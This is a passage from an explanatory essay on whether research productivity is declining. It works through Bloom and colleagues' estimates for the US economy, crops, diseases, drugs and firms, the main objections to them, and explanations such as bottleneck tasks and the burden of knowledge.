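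The budget also pays for equipment and materials, which the method converts into an equivalent number of researchers. A laboratory that pays ten researchers $100,000 each and spends another $500,000 on equipment counts as having 15 effective researchers. The method also adjusts for ability to some extent, because a less talented recruit earns less and so adds less to the total.

The wage used to calculate research effort was the average income of American men with at least four years of college. This may have risen more slowly than the pay of a graduate of constant ability, because more people went to college and the newer graduates may have been less able on average. If so, the method exaggerates both the growth of research effort and the fall in research productivity. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) therefore adds one percentage point a year to wage growth,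 which reduces the average fall for the US economy from 5.1% a year to 4.1%. Using national income per person instead of the wage gives a fall of 4.4% a year. Over the whole period, these rates amount to falls of about 20-fold and 25-fold, which are still very large but much smaller than the headline figure of 41-fold.

### The United States since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in the whole economy using the national accounts' figure for investment in "intellectual property products". This is mostly research and development, but it also includes software, music, books and films. They compared averages for each decade, except that the last period runs from 2000 to 2014.

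Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, TFP growth would also have risen 23-fold. Instead it fell to a little over half its earlier rate. The two changes multiply:

23 (rise in effort) × 1.8 (slowdown in growth) ≈ 41 (fall in research productivity).

Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two in the decline of research productivity, and the rest comes from extra research that did not speed up growth. Even if the slowdown in growth were entirely a statistical error, research productivity would have fallen 23-fold.

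The result depends much more on how Bloom and his colleagues counted effort, and on their assumption that twice as many researchers should produce twice as much growth. If two laboratories race to make the same discovery, the second adds little. Economists often allow for such duplication by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. Bloom and his colleagues tested a power of 3/4, which reduces the rise in effort from 23-fold to about 10-fold and the fall in productivity to about 19-fold. They kept a power of one in their main results for several reasons, including that economists do not agree on the right value.

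A direct count of US researchers rose much like Bloom and colleagues' main series. American firms also use foreign discoveries, so there is a case for including foreign researchers. Bloom and colleagues report that the number of researchers in the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich, had risen 3.4-fold since 1981. Using these broader counts, they found that research productivity fell at least as much as it did with their main series.

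Research productivity fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, and rising research effort accounted for all of that smaller fall. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, research productivity rose slightly because total factor productivity (TFP) growth recovered by more than research effort increased. Averaged over the whole period, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

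Dividing the fall in research productivity by TFP growth gives an estimate of β. In the 2017 working paper, the estimate for the US economy was 3.4, and using a higher rate of wage growth lowers it to 2.5. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys methods for estimating such equations and applies them to US TFP, computer chess and other software. It concludes that statistical techniques cannot fully overcome measurement problems or uncertainty about which model is correct. The conclusion that β for the economy is well above zero is safer than any particular value.

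### Following a single crop

In the late 1990s several economists replied to Jones that figures for the whole economy could be misleading. Suppose an economy has ten products, each with ten researchers who improve it by 2% a year. Later it has 100 products and 1,000 researchers, still with ten researchers per product and the same rate of improvement. Research productivity for the whole economy has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, although no product has become harder to improve. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives the same reason for studying individual industries and firms.

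Bloom and colleagues studied individual products, including computer chips and four American crops. For the crops, they measured progress by the growth in yield per acre over the next five years, after smoothing out most of the effects of weather. They measured research effort by public and private spending on breeding and genetic engineering. A second, broader measure also included spending on research into protecting crops from pests and weeds.

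| Crop, 1969–2009 | Research counted | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Breeding only | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold | −9.9% |
| Corn | Breeding and protection | 5.3-fold | Fell 12-fold | −6.2% |
| Soybeans | Breeding only | 23-fold | Fell 19-fold | −7.3% |
| Soybeans | Breeding and protection | 7.3-fold | Fell 5.8-fold | −4.4% |
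| Cotton | Breeding only | 10.6-fold | Fell 3.8-fold | −3.4% |
| Cotton | Breeding and protection | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Wheat | Breeding only | 6.1-fold | Fell 11.7-fold | −6.1% |
| Wheat | Breeding and protection | 2-fold | Fell 3.8-fold | −3.3% |

Corn yields were growing less than half as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning, because research productivity fell by more than effort rose. Cotton yields were growing almost three times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Research productivity in cotton still fell on the narrow count, because effort had risen more than tenfold, but productivity rose on the wide count, the only increase among these eight estimates.

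The two counts differ greatly, and both are partly estimated. Bloom and colleagues had figures for only eight years on how companies divided breeding research among crops, and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between them. They had no direct figures of this kind for crop protection research, so they averaged three indirect measures. The rates for particular crops are therefore rough, though the general decline is clear.

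They also studied American agriculture as a whole, using TFP instead of yields. With the wage raised by a point a year, research productivity fell by 2.7% a year from 1970 to 2007 when they counted only US research, and by 4.5% a year from 1980 to 2010 when they counted research worldwide. Without that adjustment, each fall would be about a point larger. In a 2023 review, the OECD cites evidence gathered by Clancy that progress in US agriculture has also slowed by measures other than yields, and that neither climate change nor pests can easily explain the slowdown.

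### Years of life and new drugs

Medicine required a different unit of progress, because life expectancy tends to rise by a fixed number of years and not by a fixed percentage. In the United States, life expectancy at birth has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Bloom and colleagues therefore calculated, for each disease,

years of life saved = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × proportional fall in its death rate.

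If a disease causes a fifth of all deaths, each of those deaths shortens a life by ten years, and the death rate from the disease falls by 5%, the gain is a tenth of a year of life per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people.

They could not find reliable figures for research spending on each disease, so they measured effort by the number of scientific publications about it. They also made a narrower count of only the publications on clinical trials.

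| Disease | Effort measured by | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | All publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.6% |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | 5.1% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | All publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 6.8% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | 16-fold | 23-fold | 10.1% |
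| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | All publications | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.7% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Clinical trials | 24-fold | 25-fold | 7.2% |

Research productivity for cancer rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell, which these averages don't show. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial fell from more than eight to just over one. For breast cancer, they fell from about 16 to less than one. The economists suggest that ideas in some fields may become easier to find before they become harder.

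Part of the rise may come from measuring cancer deaths by the share of patients who survived five years after diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis raises that share even if patients die at the same age as before, so the spread of screening could look like progress in treatment. The heart disease figures avoid this problem because they use the death rate among everyone aged 55 to 64.

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in the pharmaceutical industry by dividing the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year by the industry's effective researchers. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort rose 9-fold. Productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but approvals then recovered enough to reduce the overall fall to 5-fold, or 3.5% a year. The measure counts major and marginal advances equally, so the real decline could be larger or smaller if the importance of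 the average drug changed.

### Firms in three countries

Crops and diseases may not represent the rest of the economy. More companies may also have started working on the same crop, so research per company may not have risen. Bloom and colleagues therefore examined publicly traded American companies that reported research spending. They compared each company's research effort in different decades with the growth of its sales, stock-market value, number of employees or sales per employee.

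For the 469 firms with sales data spanning three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average and research productivity fell 9.2-fold, or 11.1% a year. For the 149 firms with data spanning four decades, research productivity fell 40-fold. Across all the measures and periods, the average fall ranged from 4.2% to 14.5% a year. But research productivity rose in 22% of the firms with two decades of data and in 12% of those with three.

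A company's sales are a much less direct measure of ideas than crop yields. Sales can grow through advertising or the purchase of a rival, and a successful young company normally grows more slowly as it gets larger, even if its researchers remain as inventive as ever. The economists also left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, reasoning that innovation could not have caused this. When they included these decades and counted any growth below 1% as 1%, the number of firms with three decades of data doubled, and research productivity still fell by 10.3% a year. Leaving out the shrinking firms therefore did not produce the decline, but slower growth as firms aged may have made it look steeper.

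Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund repeated the company study with three decades of data from China and Germany. In *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020), they concluded that diminishing returns to research also occurred outside the United States. In *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (2023), they reported that research productivity fell by an average of 5.2% a year in Germany and 23.8% in China. At those rates, it halves in 13 years in Germany and in three years in China.

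The Chinese figure mostly reflects how fast research expanded. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) estimate that research spending in China grew by 21.9% a year. Because spending is the denominator of research productivity, slower growth of the firms explains only about two percentage points of the decline. They suggest that Chinese firms had less to gain from catching up with foreign technology, and that the government directed research towards self-sufficiency and national security. Firms that are catching up can copy existing inventions, so China is weaker evidence than Germany that new ideas are getting harder to find.

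Studies of existing products and firms cannot rule out that research on entirely new kinds of product remained as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues point out that this would be compatible with steady growth only if the number of people creating new kinds of product had stayed constant while all the additional researchers worked on improving old ones. They consider this unlikely because they know of no growth model that predicts it for an economy with a growing population, but they acknowledge they have not ruled it out.

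### What remains after the tools have helped

Bloom and colleagues note that progress elsewhere in materials science may give a chip designer a new idea. They argue that such help from other fields cannot explain the decline they found, because it would appear as a rise in research productivity. A plant breeder who buys a computer to analyse field trials gets the same kind of help.

Suppose a laboratory spends enough to employ ten people, and four of them do arithmetic. It replaces those four with a computer that costs as much as one of them. If the laboratory makes the same progress as before, its budget now corresponds to seven effective researchers instead of ten, and its research productivity has risen by 43%. If the computer had cost as much as all four people, research productivity would not have changed. A tool therefore raises research productivity only to the extent that its benefit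 exceeds its price. Nordhaus showed that computing became very cheap, so laboratories probably kept most of the benefit.

The 41-fold fall is thus what remained after computers and other tools had helped. As a simplification,

change in research productivity = change without better tools × change due to better tools.

If better tools had contributed nothing, research productivity without them would have fallen 41-fold. If they had doubled what each effective researcher achieved, the fall without them would have been 82-fold, and with a tenfold increase it would have been 410-fold. All three cases fit the data equally well, so computers may have helped, but better tools did not help enough to offset everything that was pushing research productivity down.

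The same is true of β. A more advanced technology gives researchers better instruments and more knowledge, but may also leave them with harder problems. The exponent of about 3 for the US economy combines both effects, and the harmful one was larger.

The comparison is especially strict for the whole economy, because total research spending includes spending at computer and software companies. Researchers at those companies must improve technology enough, either directly or by helping others, to make up for their own addition to the count. The figures for corn exclude research at computer companies, so corn breeders benefited from that research while paying only for the machines.

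The argument does not carry over to the disease estimates, which use publications to measure effort. If a word processor or statistics program lets the same medical researchers write twice as many papers without saving more lives, measured effort doubles and research productivity appears to halve. Computers could therefore have contributed to the measured decline in medicine without making medical research any worse. The company figures, by contrast, could miss the benefit of a tool that every competitor buys, because it may help all of them design better products without increasing anyone's sales.

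Bloom and colleagues note that if other fields helped more at the start of a period than at the end, the decline in that help could account for some of the fall in research productivity. They knew of no evidence that this happened with chips. Computers, at least, can hardly have helped research more in the 1930s, before electronic ones existed, than in the 2000s.

Their economy-wide figures also show that the decline began before most researchers had computers. Research productivity fell 41-fold since the 1930s and 8-fold since the 1960s, which implies a fall of about 5-fold between the 1930s and the 1960s, or about 5% a year. The fall was steepest between the 1960s and the 1980s, at nearly 8% a year, and then slowed to between 2% and 3% a year up to the 2000s, as personal computers and the internet spread. This slowing is weak evidence that computers helped. The earlier fall was so steep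 partly because TFP growth slowed sharply after the early 1970s. The later fall was gentler because TFP growth was no lower in the 2000s than in the 1980s, but these figures cannot show whether computers kept it from falling.

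## Is the decline real?

Even economists who reject Bloom and colleagues' conclusion find in their own data that research effort has grown much faster than productivity, but they dispute what this gap means. It could come from measuring progress in percentages, from difficulty turning inventions into growth, or from a decline in the average researcher's ability.

### Percentages or absolute steps

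In *Must-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) thought it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. He counted 25 doublings in the density of computer chips since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first did. By the estimate he was discussing, it would also take about 25 times as many researchers, which did not surprise DeLong. Each researcher achieved a twenty-fifth as much percentage growth as in the early 1970s, but added more than a million times as much absolute density.

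A less extreme case shows how one series can support both descriptions. Suppose a technology doubles every decade while the number of researchers grows by half.

| Decade | Level of the technology | Researchers | Percentage gain per researcher | Absolute gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 to 200 | 100 | 1.00% | 1.00 units |
| Second | 200 to 400 | 150 | 0.67% | 1.33 units |
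| Third | 400 to 800 | 225 | 0.44% | 1.78 units |

Between the first decade and the third, research productivity falls by more than half in percentages and rises by 78% in units.

The diminishing-returns exponent β determines whether the two measures disagree. If research productivity is α × A^(−β), where A is the level of technology, then

absolute gain per researcher = α × A^(1 − β).

This rises as technology advances if β is below 1, and falls if β is above 1. For chips, the magazine Asterisk cites 35% annual growth in density and a 7% annual fall in research productivity, which puts β at about 0.2. DeLong's objection therefore reverses the result for chips.

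Counting progress in absolute steps rather than percentages does not reverse the result for the US economy, where Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3. Their figures imply that total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year on average, which roughly triples it in 75 years. Counting absolute steps would therefore shrink the 41-fold fall in research productivity to about 13-fold, which is still a large decline. The choice of unit matters most for technologies that have improved enormously, and the economy as a whole has improved far less than chips have.

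The blogger at Nintil measured research on chips in other ways, including using different sets of companies and adjusting for ordinary inflation instead of wages, and still found a decline. The blogger suggested that the growth models might be wrong, rather than science, since the economy-wide trend looks much the same throughout the period. On this view, science has always needed exponentially growing effort to produce exponential progress, and nothing went wrong in any particular decade. This is a reasonable objection to calling the decline a crisis, but not to the claim that it happened.

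### Counting patents instead of growth

In most growth models, researchers produce ideas and ideas raise output. Bloom and colleagues compared research directly with output, so they could not tell a failure at the first step from one at the second. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) examines the two steps separately, using patents to measure ideas.

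Researchers linked US patents to confidential Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers outside farming, from 1977 to 2021. Many earlier studies had used only companies listed on the stock market, whose share of US patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period. The Census records also include small firms and firms that design products but outsource the manufacturing.

In Fort and colleagues' data, research spending rose 2.9-fold after inflation, and patents rose faster. By the 2010s, firms obtained about 1.5 times as many patents per dollar of research as in the late 1970s. Among listed companies alone, patents per dollar fell, so a study limited to them would have reached the opposite conclusion. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices instead of researchers' wages. Wages generally rose faster than prices, so patents per effective researcher would have risen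 by more.

Firms could obtain more patents by patenting smaller ideas. To allow for this, Fort and colleagues also counted the citations patents received from other firms within five years, and the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both measures were higher per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start, though breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet and then dropped sharply.

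Fort and colleagues next examined how a firm's patenting changed with its research spending. When a firm spent 10% more, it obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s. The extra money may not have produced the extra patents, because a promising idea can lead a firm both to spend more and to patent more. But this effect would have to have grown steadily to explain the rise, and a growing supply of promising ideas would itself be evidence against the view that ideas are getting harder to find.

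In a third test, Fort and colleagues looked for a decline common to all firms after allowing for each firm's research spending. They found a clear decline in only two of 18 versions of the test, but one of those two is the most direct comparison, between patents granted and research spending. In that version, the number of patents grew much more slowly than spending alone would have predicted. The evidence that ideas are as easy to find as ever is therefore less uniform than the paper's title suggests.

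The link from patents to growth held up better. Firms whose patent stock grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the later years. Growth not explained by a firm's own patents declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less than before from one another's ideas.

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms keep some inventions secret and the patent office may become more or less willing to grant applications. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and could be getting harder to find. The steady link between patents and growth makes it less likely that patents have become worthless, but it isn't evidence about unpatented ideas.

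The units also differ, which brings back DeLong's objection. Suppose an industry holds 1,000 patents, and its ten researchers add 100 more, or ten each. Later it holds 4,000, and 30 researchers add 450, or 15 each. Patents per researcher have risen by half, much like the rise per dollar in the Census data. But the stock grew by 10% at first and by 11.25% later, with three times as many researchers, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell from 1 percentage point to 0.375.

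Both papers could be right. A rise in patents per researcher suggests that β is below 1, which conflicts with the estimate of about 3 for the whole economy, but it does not show that β is zero. Fort and colleagues test the link to output using the percentage growth of each firm's patent stock. As its stock grows, a firm therefore needs more new patents each time to get the same boost to its sales.

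### Ideas that are harder to sell

If firms still invent as well as they used to, something else must be holding back growth. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used Census records of US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns to a firm's research had risen sharply. But rivals' research had also become more effective. Ando and colleagues conclude that this made innovations obsolete sooner and reduced what research added to productivity growth.

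Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on research and 15% of its accumulated know-how becomes obsolete each year. The value of its know-how will level off at about $667 million. If 25% becomes obsolete each year, it will level off at $400 million, even though the researchers are as inventive as before. This could explain how research became more rewarding for individual firms without speeding up their combined growth. The evidence covers only manufacturing, though, and by the 2010s manufacturers received less than a third of the patents in Fort and colleagues' data.

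An essay in Asterisk blames markets, arguing that good inventions now have more trouble reaching customers. In its hypothetical example, plant breeders produce better seeds every year, but farmers hesitate to buy them. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would count this as a failure of research.

The essay's main evidence concerns competition between firms. Suppose two companies have the same number of workers, and one produces 20 units per worker and the other 10, for an average of 15. If the better company improves to 22 but its share of the combined workforce falls to 40%, the average drops to 14.8. *Asterisk* cites research by Decker and colleagues, who used the same Census records and found that US firms had kept improving at about the usual rate while less productive ones gained market share. It also reports, from an earlier version of Fort and colleagues' work,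 that the average patent's stock market value had fallen.

The explanation fits recent decades much better than the whole record. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity in the US economy fell 1.7-fold. If research had in fact stayed as productive as in the 1980s, markets would have had to waste about 40% of the growth it made possible, which is a lot but not absurd. To explain the full 41-fold fall since the 1930s, they would have had to waste almost 98%.

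Errors in TFP as a measure of innovation also can't plausibly explain the whole decline in research productivity. TFP changes with regulation and competition as well as innovation, and it may miss improvements in the quality of goods. But if measured growth is 1% a year, true growth would have to be about 41% a year for research productivity to have stayed at its 1930s level.

Poor markets also cannot explain declines that appear before a product reaches customers. For example, new drug approvals per effective researcher have fallen, and regulators approve a drug before doctors prescribe it. Weak sales might discourage a company from starting a trial, but it would then also spend less on research.

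### Who becomes a researcher

Even if each researcher achieves less, the problems may not be harder. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the average researcher has become less able because research now employs a much larger share of the workforce. If the most talented people were already researchers in 1960, later expansion had to draw on less talented people.

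Ekerdt and Wu could not observe ability directly, so they inferred it from pay. They looked at American graduates who moved into or out of research between 2013 and 2015, and assumed that these people had been close to choosing the other career. In research, those who moved earned about 6% less than those who stayed, while outside research they earned about 17% more than those who stayed. People who were close to choosing either career thus seemed less able than the average researcher but more able than the average graduate in other work.

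Ekerdt and Wu estimated that the average ability of researchers had fallen by 49%, mostly because of the growth of college education. Graduates rose from about 10% of the labour force in 1960 to 37% in 2017. The spread of graduates' pay widened over the same period, as one would expect if colleges had begun to admit people with a wider range of ability. Ekerdt and Wu made their estimate by fitting a model to these patterns.

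Ekerdt and Wu attribute all of the widening in pay to changes in who went to college. If employers simply began to pay their best graduates more, the model exaggerates the fall in ability. Ekerdt and Wu checked it against an earlier study, which estimated that graduates' pay advantage in 2010 would have been about 30% higher if their average ability had not declined. Their model gives 32%, which is at least in line with that estimate.

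In their 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu present evidence that does not depend on pay. They compare two generations of young Americans who took the same aptitude test. Scientists and engineers in the later generation had lower and more varied scores, while other workers' scores did not change in this way. Ekerdt and Wu also follow inventors through their first ten years of patenting. Those who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They warn that this gap could reflect differences in experience instead of ability, since newer inventors may need longer to learn what is already known.

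In a newer summary that extends the data to 2021, Ekerdt and Wu say that average ability halved and that the true decline in research productivity is therefore half of what earlier studies found. If each of today's researchers counts as half a researcher of 1960, the 8-fold fall since the 1960s becomes about 4-fold. Bloom and colleagues had already tested a similar correction by adding a percentage point a year to wage growth. A halving over 57 years amounts to about 1.2% a year, so applying both corrections would largely count the same change twice.

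Correcting for ability has a larger effect on β. With steady growth,

β = growth of research input ÷ growth of technology.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year. With TFP growth of 1.5%, this gives a β of about 1.7. Subtracting the decline in researchers' ability leaves research input growing by only about 1.4% a year, which gives a β of 0.93. This is close to 1, the value at which a researcher of constant ability makes the same absolute progress each year, but a smaller and smaller percentage gain.

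The distinction matters for forecasts because the fall in ability should stop when research stops taking a larger share of the workforce, whereas a positive β keeps slowing progress for as long as technology advances. In the model, long-run growth equals the growth rate of the labour force divided by β. If the labour force grows by 1% a year, correcting β raises predicted long-run growth from about 0.6% to 1.1%.

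### Disruptive papers and missing references

Another line of evidence comes from citations. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using an index of how far each one displaced the work it built on. They reasoned that later researchers who rely on a disruptive paper will cite it without also citing its predecessors. The index looks at later papers that cite the original paper, its references, or both:

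disruption = (papers citing only the original − papers citing both) ÷ all these papers.

If five later papers cite only the original paper, two cite both it and its references, and three cite only its references, the index is (5 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.3. It can range from −1 to 1. Park and his colleagues found that the average for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they examined. They also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant, so the falling average does not mean major breakthroughs disappeared.

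The index is sensitive to gaps in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot record later papers as citing those references, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* (2024) that such papers were more common among older records and produced most of the apparent decline. Park and his colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline remained statistically significant when they excluded those papers.

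Longer reference lists cause a separate problem because they tend to pull the index towards zero. A paper that cites 50 earlier works gives later researchers many more chances to cite one of its references than a paper that cites ten. Alexander Petersen and colleagues made this criticism in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024). Online databases and reference software make it easier to find and cite earlier work, so computers could have lowered the measured disruptiveness of science without changing the discoveries. Some decline may remain after these corrections, but its size is too uncertain to add much to the evidence from yields, drugs and TFP.

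### What the objections change about tools

Percentages are still the right unit for asking whether better tools make better toolmakers, because the feedback gain compares one proportional improvement with the next. A technology that improves by the same number of units each round improves by a shrinking percentage, so it keeps progressing but doesn't compound. Absolute steps are more useful for asking whether tools helped researchers at all. A chip designer who adds a million times as much density as her predecessor did is clearly getting a lot of help, and computers are an obvious source of it.

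If Fort and colleagues are right, the loop loses more of its gains after the research is done. Computers could have made inventors more productive, as the rise in patents per dollar would suggest, while firms and markets turned less of the result into growth. Better research tools would then do little for growth until something else changed. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from EIG, the think tank where Goldschlag works, applies the argument to AI. It argues that adding researchers, including artificial ones, is the remedy if falling gains per researcher are the main constraint, but will achieve less if the constraint is elsewhere.

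Computing was a subject of invention as well as an aid to it, which complicates the patent evidence. Firms in the information sector, which includes software and data processing, obtained 37% of breakthrough patents in the 2010s. Computers may have made many of these inventions possible, but the patents are not evidence that computers made chemists or engineers better at inventing other things.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers has fallen since the 1960s. If so, tools would have had to make up for less able researchers as well as harder problems to keep research productivity constant, so their failure to do so reflects somewhat less badly on them. Computers may have contributed to the fall in ability by letting people who could not have managed the calculations by hand do research, although Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of it to the spread of college education.

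None of these corrections removes the decline in percentage terms over the whole period since the 1930s. The blogger at Nintil points out that this is puzzling if tools improve along with everything else. The particle physics laboratory CERN is far more complicated than Marie and Pierre Curie's laboratory, but its builders had computers and better materials. The blogger could not explain why the difficulty of research should grow faster than the power of tools.

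## Why faster tools did not raise the yield of research

Computers may have sped up only part of a researcher's work. The remaining problems may be harder than the old ones, or take longer to learn about. Laboratories may have sped up a step that was not holding them back, and new tools may take decades to produce benefits. More than one of these explanations can be true, but some explain only why computers helped less than expected. That would leave research productivity roughly where it was, so something else must have caused the decline.

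### The part of the work that stays slow

A bottleneck task is a step that a tool does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how strict the limit can be. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

Licklider estimated that preparation took 85% of his "thinking" time. If a computer made preparation ten times as fast, 100 hours of work would shrink to 23.5, with 8.5 hours of preparation and the same 15 hours of other work. That is a 4.3-fold speed-up. The speed-up would be 6.3-fold if preparation were a hundred times as fast, and 6.7-fold if it were instant. The first tenfold improvement therefore saves much more time than all the later ones together.

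Suppose that every American researcher had gained the full 6.7-fold. Research productivity in the US economy fell by an average of 5.1% a year, and a decline at that rate would cancel the gain in about 37 years. If the whole gain had arrived between the 1960s and the 2000s, research productivity would have fallen about 53-fold without it, instead of the measured 8-fold. Nobody has shown that researchers gained anything like this much. The 85% is one man's estimate of part of his own working day, and a scientist also teaches, applies for grants and waits for equipment.

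The maximum speed-up depends heavily on that percentage. If computers can take over half of a researcher's work, they can at most double the researcher's speed, and the decline in research productivity would cancel that gain in about 14 years. Yudkowsky suggested that Engelbart might have overestimated tenfold how much of the work a computer could help with. If Licklider's figure of 85% were too high by the same factor, computers could take over only 8.5% of the work. The maximum speed-up would then be 1.09-fold, which the decline would cancel in less than two years.

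Amdahl's formula assumes that people go on doing the same work. But researchers often use a faster tool to attempt something they could not do before, as meteorologists did when they began to forecast by computer. Counting the hours saved leaves out the value of a forecast that nobody could have made by hand. Engelbart expected most of the benefit of computers to come from such changes. The formula therefore limits how much sooner a team can finish its existing research, but not how much better its research can become.

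Some bottleneck tasks don't involve thinking. If a trial has to follow patients for five years, analysing the results faster does little to shorten it. AI systems that do research face similar delays, since an experiment may take far longer to run than to program. Bottlenecks limit how much computers can raise productivity, but they don't explain why it fell, because even a researcher whose computer saved no time would be as productive as before unless the work itself had become harder.

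### Easy discoveries come first

The simplest explanation for research becoming harder is that people make the easiest discoveries first. Economists call this "fishing out", after a lake that yields fewer fish each year. BP, for example, is running out of easy drilling sites.

Jack Scannell, who studies the drug industry, and the modeller Jim Bosley distrust this explanation. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), they complain that people who talk about low-hanging fruit seldom define it and underestimate how difficult past discoveries were. Penicillin may look easy now because everyone knows it works. Their most serious objection is that the argument can become circular. If the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that researchers find fewer of them per dollar, then "the problems got harder" merely restates the decline.

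Avoiding circular reasoning requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on how well researchers did. Weather forecasting has one, because forecasters can calculate in advance how much more computing a finer model of the atmosphere needs. Research on crops, drugs and most other subjects has no comparable formula.

Other signs of a slowdown are ambiguous. *The Innovation Paradox* (2023) cites work by Huebner, who counted notable inventions through history and found a declining trend in breakthroughs, and by Luo and Wood, who found that the average inventor now has fewer patents. Fewer patents per inventor could mean that inventions are harder to find or that more people now work on each one.

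There is also reason to expect research to become easier, since new knowledge gives researchers more to build on and better instruments. *The prominent and heterogeneous gender disparities in scientific novelty* (2024) presents both this view and the pessimistic one, and cites a description of some new technologies as inventions in "the method of invention". The estimates of β for the US economy suggest that harder problems have outweighed these benefits.

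### The burden of knowledge

Research could become harder even if the supply of undiscovered ideas never shrank, because a newcomer has to learn what is already known before adding to it. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom) called this the burden of knowledge. Knowledge can't be handed to a new owner in a day as a machine can, because every person is born knowing very little and learns at a limited rate. He argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008) that inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower subject, which makes them depend on colleagues.

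Jones's example of dependence is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip design. According to the account Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. He estimated how much knowledge a patent drew on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those had cited, and so on.

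| Measure | Change over time | Difference between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 | Larger teams where more earlier patents lie behind the invention |
| Age at first patent | Rose by 0.66 years per decade | Almost none |
| Chance that someone who invents alone changes field between patents | Fell by about 6% per decade | Lower where more earlier patents lie behind the invention |

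Teams grew in all 36 of the technological categories he examined, and inventors changed fields less often in 34. In 31 of the categories, the average age at first patent was about 29. This surprised him, because one would expect inventors in nuclear technology to need more preparation than inventors of furniture.

Jones explains this by how people choose careers. If a field demanded more study than others for the same income, fewer people would enter it. Those who did would face less competition and earn more. People would keep moving between fields until lifetime incomes were equal. In his model, people in every field then choose to study for the same length of time, so a nuclear engineer studies as long as a furniture designer but learns a smaller share of a larger subject. However, Jones built the model to fit a pattern he had already found, so that pattern cannot also test it.

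The age data are the weakest part of the evidence. US patents do not record dates of birth, so Jones looked inventors up on a website that compiled birthdays from public records. Searches required a postal code, which inventors gave only when they had not yet assigned the rights to an employer or anyone else. He found ages for 7.5% of US inventors, and he warns that they were not a random sample. The upward trend comes from people who first patented between the ages of about 25 and 35, and it disappears among those who started later.

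Later starts also explain little of the decline in research productivity. At 0.66 years per decade, the starting age would rise by about four and a half years over seven decades. Inventors who would otherwise have worked from 29 to 65 would lose about an eighth of their careers, whereas research productivity fell 41-fold.

Larger teams could matter more. If each inventor takes part in as many patents as before but shares each one with more people, the rise in team size lowers the number of patents per inventor by 26% over the period, or about 1.2% a year. US research productivity fell by 2% to 3% a year between the 1980s and the 2000s, so larger teams could account for roughly half of this decline. This estimate holds only if a patent by a large team is worth no more than one by a small team, which may well be wrong.

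Teams may also have grown because working together became easier. Agrawal and Goldfarb found that two universities wrote considerably more papers together once both had joined the computer network BITNET. Joining did not change how much their researchers needed to know. Easier communication might even encourage people to specialise, because they can find a colleague who knows the rest. Jones's best reply is that inventors were studying for longer while their expertise became narrower. If there were no more to learn than before, longer study should have made them broader. But students may also stay longer at university because employers demand higher degrees or because good jobs are scarce.

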